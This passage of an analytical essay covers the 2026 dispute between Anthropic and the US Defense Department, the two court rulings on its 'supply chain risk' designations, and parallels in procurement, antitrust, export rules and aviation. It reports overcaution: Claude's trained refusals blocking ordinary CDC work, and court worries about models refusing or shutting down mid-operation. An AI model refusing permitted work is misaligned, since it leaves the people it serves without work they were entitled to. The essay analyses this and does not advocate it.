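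Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March, under two laws that give the risk similar names but define it differently.

| | Defence procurement law (section 3252) | Supply chain security law of 2018 (section 4713) |
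|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An adversary's | Any person's |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | The same, plus extracting data or otherwise manipulating a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
| Result | Designation set aside, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

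### The California ruling

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could do neither, because a deployed model doesn't change, Anthropic can't access it, and a new version replaces it only after the Department has tested and approved the new version.

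The government offered no evidence to the contrary. It argued instead that a future version of Claude might contain hidden changes that would be hard to detect, but conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The difference, it said, was that it did not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Judge Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements, which the First Amendment protects. She reasoned that signing the Department's contract term would not have removed any danger that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude, so the refusal to sign could not by itself explain the punishment. She also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say the two sides were "very close", and that officials later discussed working with Anthropic on its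 Mythos model.

She also held that the government had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond, and that the company did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. But she did not question the Department's right to choose another supplier.

### The appeals ruling and the dissent

Under the 2018 law, challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation. They held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive, because the law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that they accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does,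 not why Anthropic does it".

On this view, Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Anthropic said it had no kill switch. The majority replied that each new version involves new training, and that the Department can't keep using old versions forever. They added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing work that government users requested. In one case, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had been using the ordinary commercial model. According to Judge Lin's order, Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem.

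The majority also relied on an incident in which an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation, which news reports in the court record identified as the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Department that the company did not object to Claude's use in the operation. The majority thought the dispute still left the Department unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

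The two courts interpreted the same events differently on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Department kept buying from it, and that the Department acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Michael's memorandum supports either interpretation, because it lists both the contract terms and the statements to the press among his reasons. Judge Lin also placed more of the burden on the government. Once she found that speech was a substantial motive, the government had to show that it would have done the same without the speech.

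The two rulings are compatible. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's view of the narrower law but held that it did not control cases under the 2018 law.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She pointed out that "manipulate" appears in the law beside words such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deliberate, deceptive acts of subversion. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

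Her warning is persuasive because every major provider trains its models to refuse some requests. If such training creates a supply chain risk, they all create one, and the Department can choose which of them to designate. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint about the uncertainty for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. Still, the majority's reading of "any person" is a natural one, and the phrase is broader than "adversary" in the older law.

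On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the advance notice Congress required. The majority had treated any such error as harmless because Anthropic later got to respond and failed to change his mind. On 20 November, with the request still undecided, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that he expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but the designation stands until it does.

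### Declining a use and depending on a vendor

Anthropic's argument starts from a seller's ordinary freedom to say what its product is unfit for. A brake maker that refuses to supply a vehicle too heavy for its brakes, for example, is not trying to run the carmaker. Amodei accepted that the Department, not a private company, makes military decisions. He presented the limits as based on knowledge of how Claude fails, which Anthropic has and the Department mostly lacks.

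This argument fits autonomous weapons better than surveillance. Anthropic made Claude, so its opinion on whether Claude can tell a soldier from a farmer deserves weight. But whether the government should compile files on its own citizens depends mostly on what kind of country they want, and an AI company has no special knowledge of that. On surveillance, Anthropic can claim only the freedom any citizen or business has to refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong. That claim is respectable, but it doesn't give the company authority to decide for others.

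The government argues that voters can remove a president, and courts and Congress can restrain one, while nobody outside Anthropic chose its executives. On this view, if the law allows too much surveillance, Congress should change it. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for a think tank that supports the administration, complains that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. The appeals court's majority likewise held that balancing these risks is a job for the President and the Secretary. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

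The best evidence for this worry is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told him that the Department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to either prohibition. If that is accurate, an officer might have had to wait for a software company's answer during an attack. Anthropic could reply that a rule with an emergency exception is looser than a rule without one, but no army would want to have to ask a company for permission in an emergency.

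Contract terms and trained refusals pose different problems for the Department. Anthropic couldn't detect a breach of the Claude Gov terms, let alone stop an operation, so the two prohibitions gave it no practical veto. A trained refusal can interrupt a task without warning, as the CDC found. The Department therefore had more reason to worry about the limits built into Claude than the ones it was trying to remove from the contract. Testing each version before use, as the Department already did, could reduce that danger.

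Neither court held that the Department had to buy Claude or that Anthropic had to sell it without restrictions. They disagreed about whether the government could also label the company a danger. The answer affects every supplier's incentives. In the refusal model, turning away the small software firm cost the provider $50,000 in margin. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood in full, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars because other customers would leave too. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns.

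The refusal also did little to stop the uses that Anthropic feared. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Department. Hegseth had told Amodei that there were many other vendors. A supplier's claim to refuse a government is strongest when the government can easily buy elsewhere, but its refusal then has the least effect. If Anthropic had been the only company able to supply such a model, its refusal would have settled national policy, and the objection that nobody elected Anthropic would have been much harder to answer.

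### A purchasing clause for every supplier

A government can avoid such disputes by stating its terms before anyone bids. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government, proposed a standard clause for AI contracts. The first draft would have let the government use an AI system for any lawful purpose and prohibited the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

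The clause would have overridden usage policies without accusing anyone of sabotage. It would have applied to all bidders alike, and a company that rejected it could have kept its other customers. This is a fairer way to assert public authority than announcing a designation on social media. Complying would have been harder for limits built into the model, because a provider can delete a contract term quickly but may have to train or configure a separate model to remove a refusal.

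The CDC's experience shows why an agency might want such a clause, since limits designed for the public can block its staff's ordinary work. But "lawful" is a weak standard where no law covers a use, and the supplier's policy may be the only rule that applies. For example, an agency that used an agent to decide benefit claims without human review would violate both Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies, but might not break any law.

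GSA has since revised the draft, but the first version is still a useful example of how far a government can go as a customer, without passing a law. A government can't reach private deployments this way, so the hospital's purchasing agent would still run under whatever conditions the model provider chose.

### A few companies deciding for everyone

Private customers instead object that a few companies could in effect ban a kind of agent without a vote, a public hearing or an independent appeal. Nearly all the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues examined relied on models from three companies, so a refusal by all three could amount to a ban. These companies also sell agents themselves, so a refusal can weaken a competitor, as OpenAI's planned withdrawal from Cursor would have done.

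American competition law mostly leaves a single company free to choose its customers, a principle the Supreme Court stated in *United States v. Colgate* (1919). Companies that agree with their competitors to refuse someone face much greater legal risk. In the 1930s a guild of dress designers refused to sell to shops that also stocked copies of its members' designs. It investigated shops, held hearings and imposed penalties. The guild argued that it was only stopping theft, but in 1941 the Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and compared the guild to an "extra-governmental agency". The Court reasoned that even if copying was wrong, the designers had no right to set up their own system for punishing it.

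A safety motive doesn't necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers prohibited its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the engineers could not substitute their own judgement for its. Model providers that agreed among themselves to refuse agents without spending limits would have a better case, since they would not be fixing prices, but their lawyers would probably still advise against it.

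Competition law discourages providers from jointly refusing to serve a customer, who could get around a single provider's refusal by renting another model. Providers can still share information about misuse, and each can adopt a published safety standard on its own. A legislature could also exempt specific safety agreements from competition law or set the limits itself, which would answer the complaint that nobody elected the providers.

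Competition among providers gives developers some protection against abuse. If one provider treats a developer unfairly, the developer can go to another with different rules. Anyone who wants suppliers to be effective gatekeepers has to accept less of that protection or ask the state to replace it, for example by requiring suppliers to publish their reasons and allow appeals to someone outside the company.

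### When the state gives suppliers their orders

Governments also use suppliers to enforce decisions officials have already made. Chinese AI companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China, which let them use hardware they could not lawfully import. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

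To comply with the rule, a data centre operator has to find out who its large customers are and who owns them. This makes it an appointed gatekeeper, much like the cloud companies in Heim and colleagues' proposal. The rule also makes it harder to get around a refusal, because a Chinese company turned away by one operator faces the same licence requirement at the next. The company can still look for operators that don't use American chips or that hide whom they serve.

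The rule depends on the customer's nationality and how much computing it rents, which leaves the operator little room to judge. Because the operator doesn't have to work out whether a customer's agents are dangerous, the rule is easier to apply than a usage policy, but much cruder. A Chinese company training a model to find new medicines could need the same licence as one building weapons.

Months earlier, the same government had punished Anthropic for restricting a customer. The two positions are consistent if the government should decide and suppliers should carry out its decisions, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that suppliers provide an independent check. A supplier acting on a licence rule has clear authority, but it will not use that authority against the government that gave it.

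### Warnings that airlines could ignore

Aviation regulators can turn a supplier's warning into an order. In July 2023 RTX, the parent company of the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, disclosed that contaminated metal powder had been used to make discs for the engines of many Airbus A320neo aircraft. The contamination could cause cracks, and a disc that breaks at full speed can throw metal through the side of an aircraft. A rotor in one such engine had already broken apart during a take-off in December 2022, and the pilots had stopped the aircraft in time.

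The next month the FAA issued an airworthiness directive that required airlines to inspect suspect discs with ultrasound and replace any cracked ones. It later extended the inspections to other parts. RTX expected an average of about 350 aircraft to be grounded through 2026. Airlines hated this, but the directive spared each of them from choosing between grounding its aircraft and losing passengers to a competitor that kept flying.

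In 2011 Boeing sent operators of the MD-11, a three-engined aircraft, a service letter about a metal ring in the mounting between engine pylon and wing. Boeing reported four failures of the part, on three aircraft, but wrote that a failure would not endanger the flight. It recommended checking the part during a visual inspection every five years. A service letter is advice, so operators did not have to follow it, and nobody had to tell the FAA whether they had.

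On 4 November 2025 a UPS MD-11 lost its left engine and pylon as it took off from Louisville, Kentucky, and crashed, killing the three crew and 12 people on the ground. In January 2026 the NTSB reported that the same ring on that aircraft had cracked from fatigue and broken, and that the metal lugs around it also had fatigue cracks. The board had not yet determined the probable cause. The FAA had issued an emergency directive within days of the crash that grounded MD-11s until operators inspected them.

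A directive in 2011 might not have saved the flight, because an order to repeat the same visual inspection every five years might well have missed a crack inside the mounting. The more serious weakness was Boeing's judgement that the failure was harmless, which gave the FAA little reason to order anything and operators little reason to hurry. Pratt & Whitney's warning led to a directive because the company described the fault as dangerous. A regulator can give a warning legal force, but the regulator usually starts with the supplier's own opinion of how serious the problem is.

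AI suppliers' warnings currently resemble the service letter. If a model provider discovered that purchasing agents often misread a change of unit, it could correct the model for every customer, which Boeing could not do with a metal ring. But if the remedy was a price check in each customer's program, the provider could only recommend the check, or require it as a condition of supply and hope customers were truthful about adding it. A busy firm that had never seen the mistake might not read the email recommending the check.

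An equivalent of the airworthiness directive for purchasing agents would require firms to install the check or switch off the agent, whichever model they used. Someone would first have to decide that a purchasing error was serious enough to justify a directive, and would then have to know which firms to send it to. The FAA can reach the owner of every US-registered MD-11 because it keeps a register of aircraft. Nobody keeps a register of purchasing agents, and the closest thing to one is each model provider's customer list.
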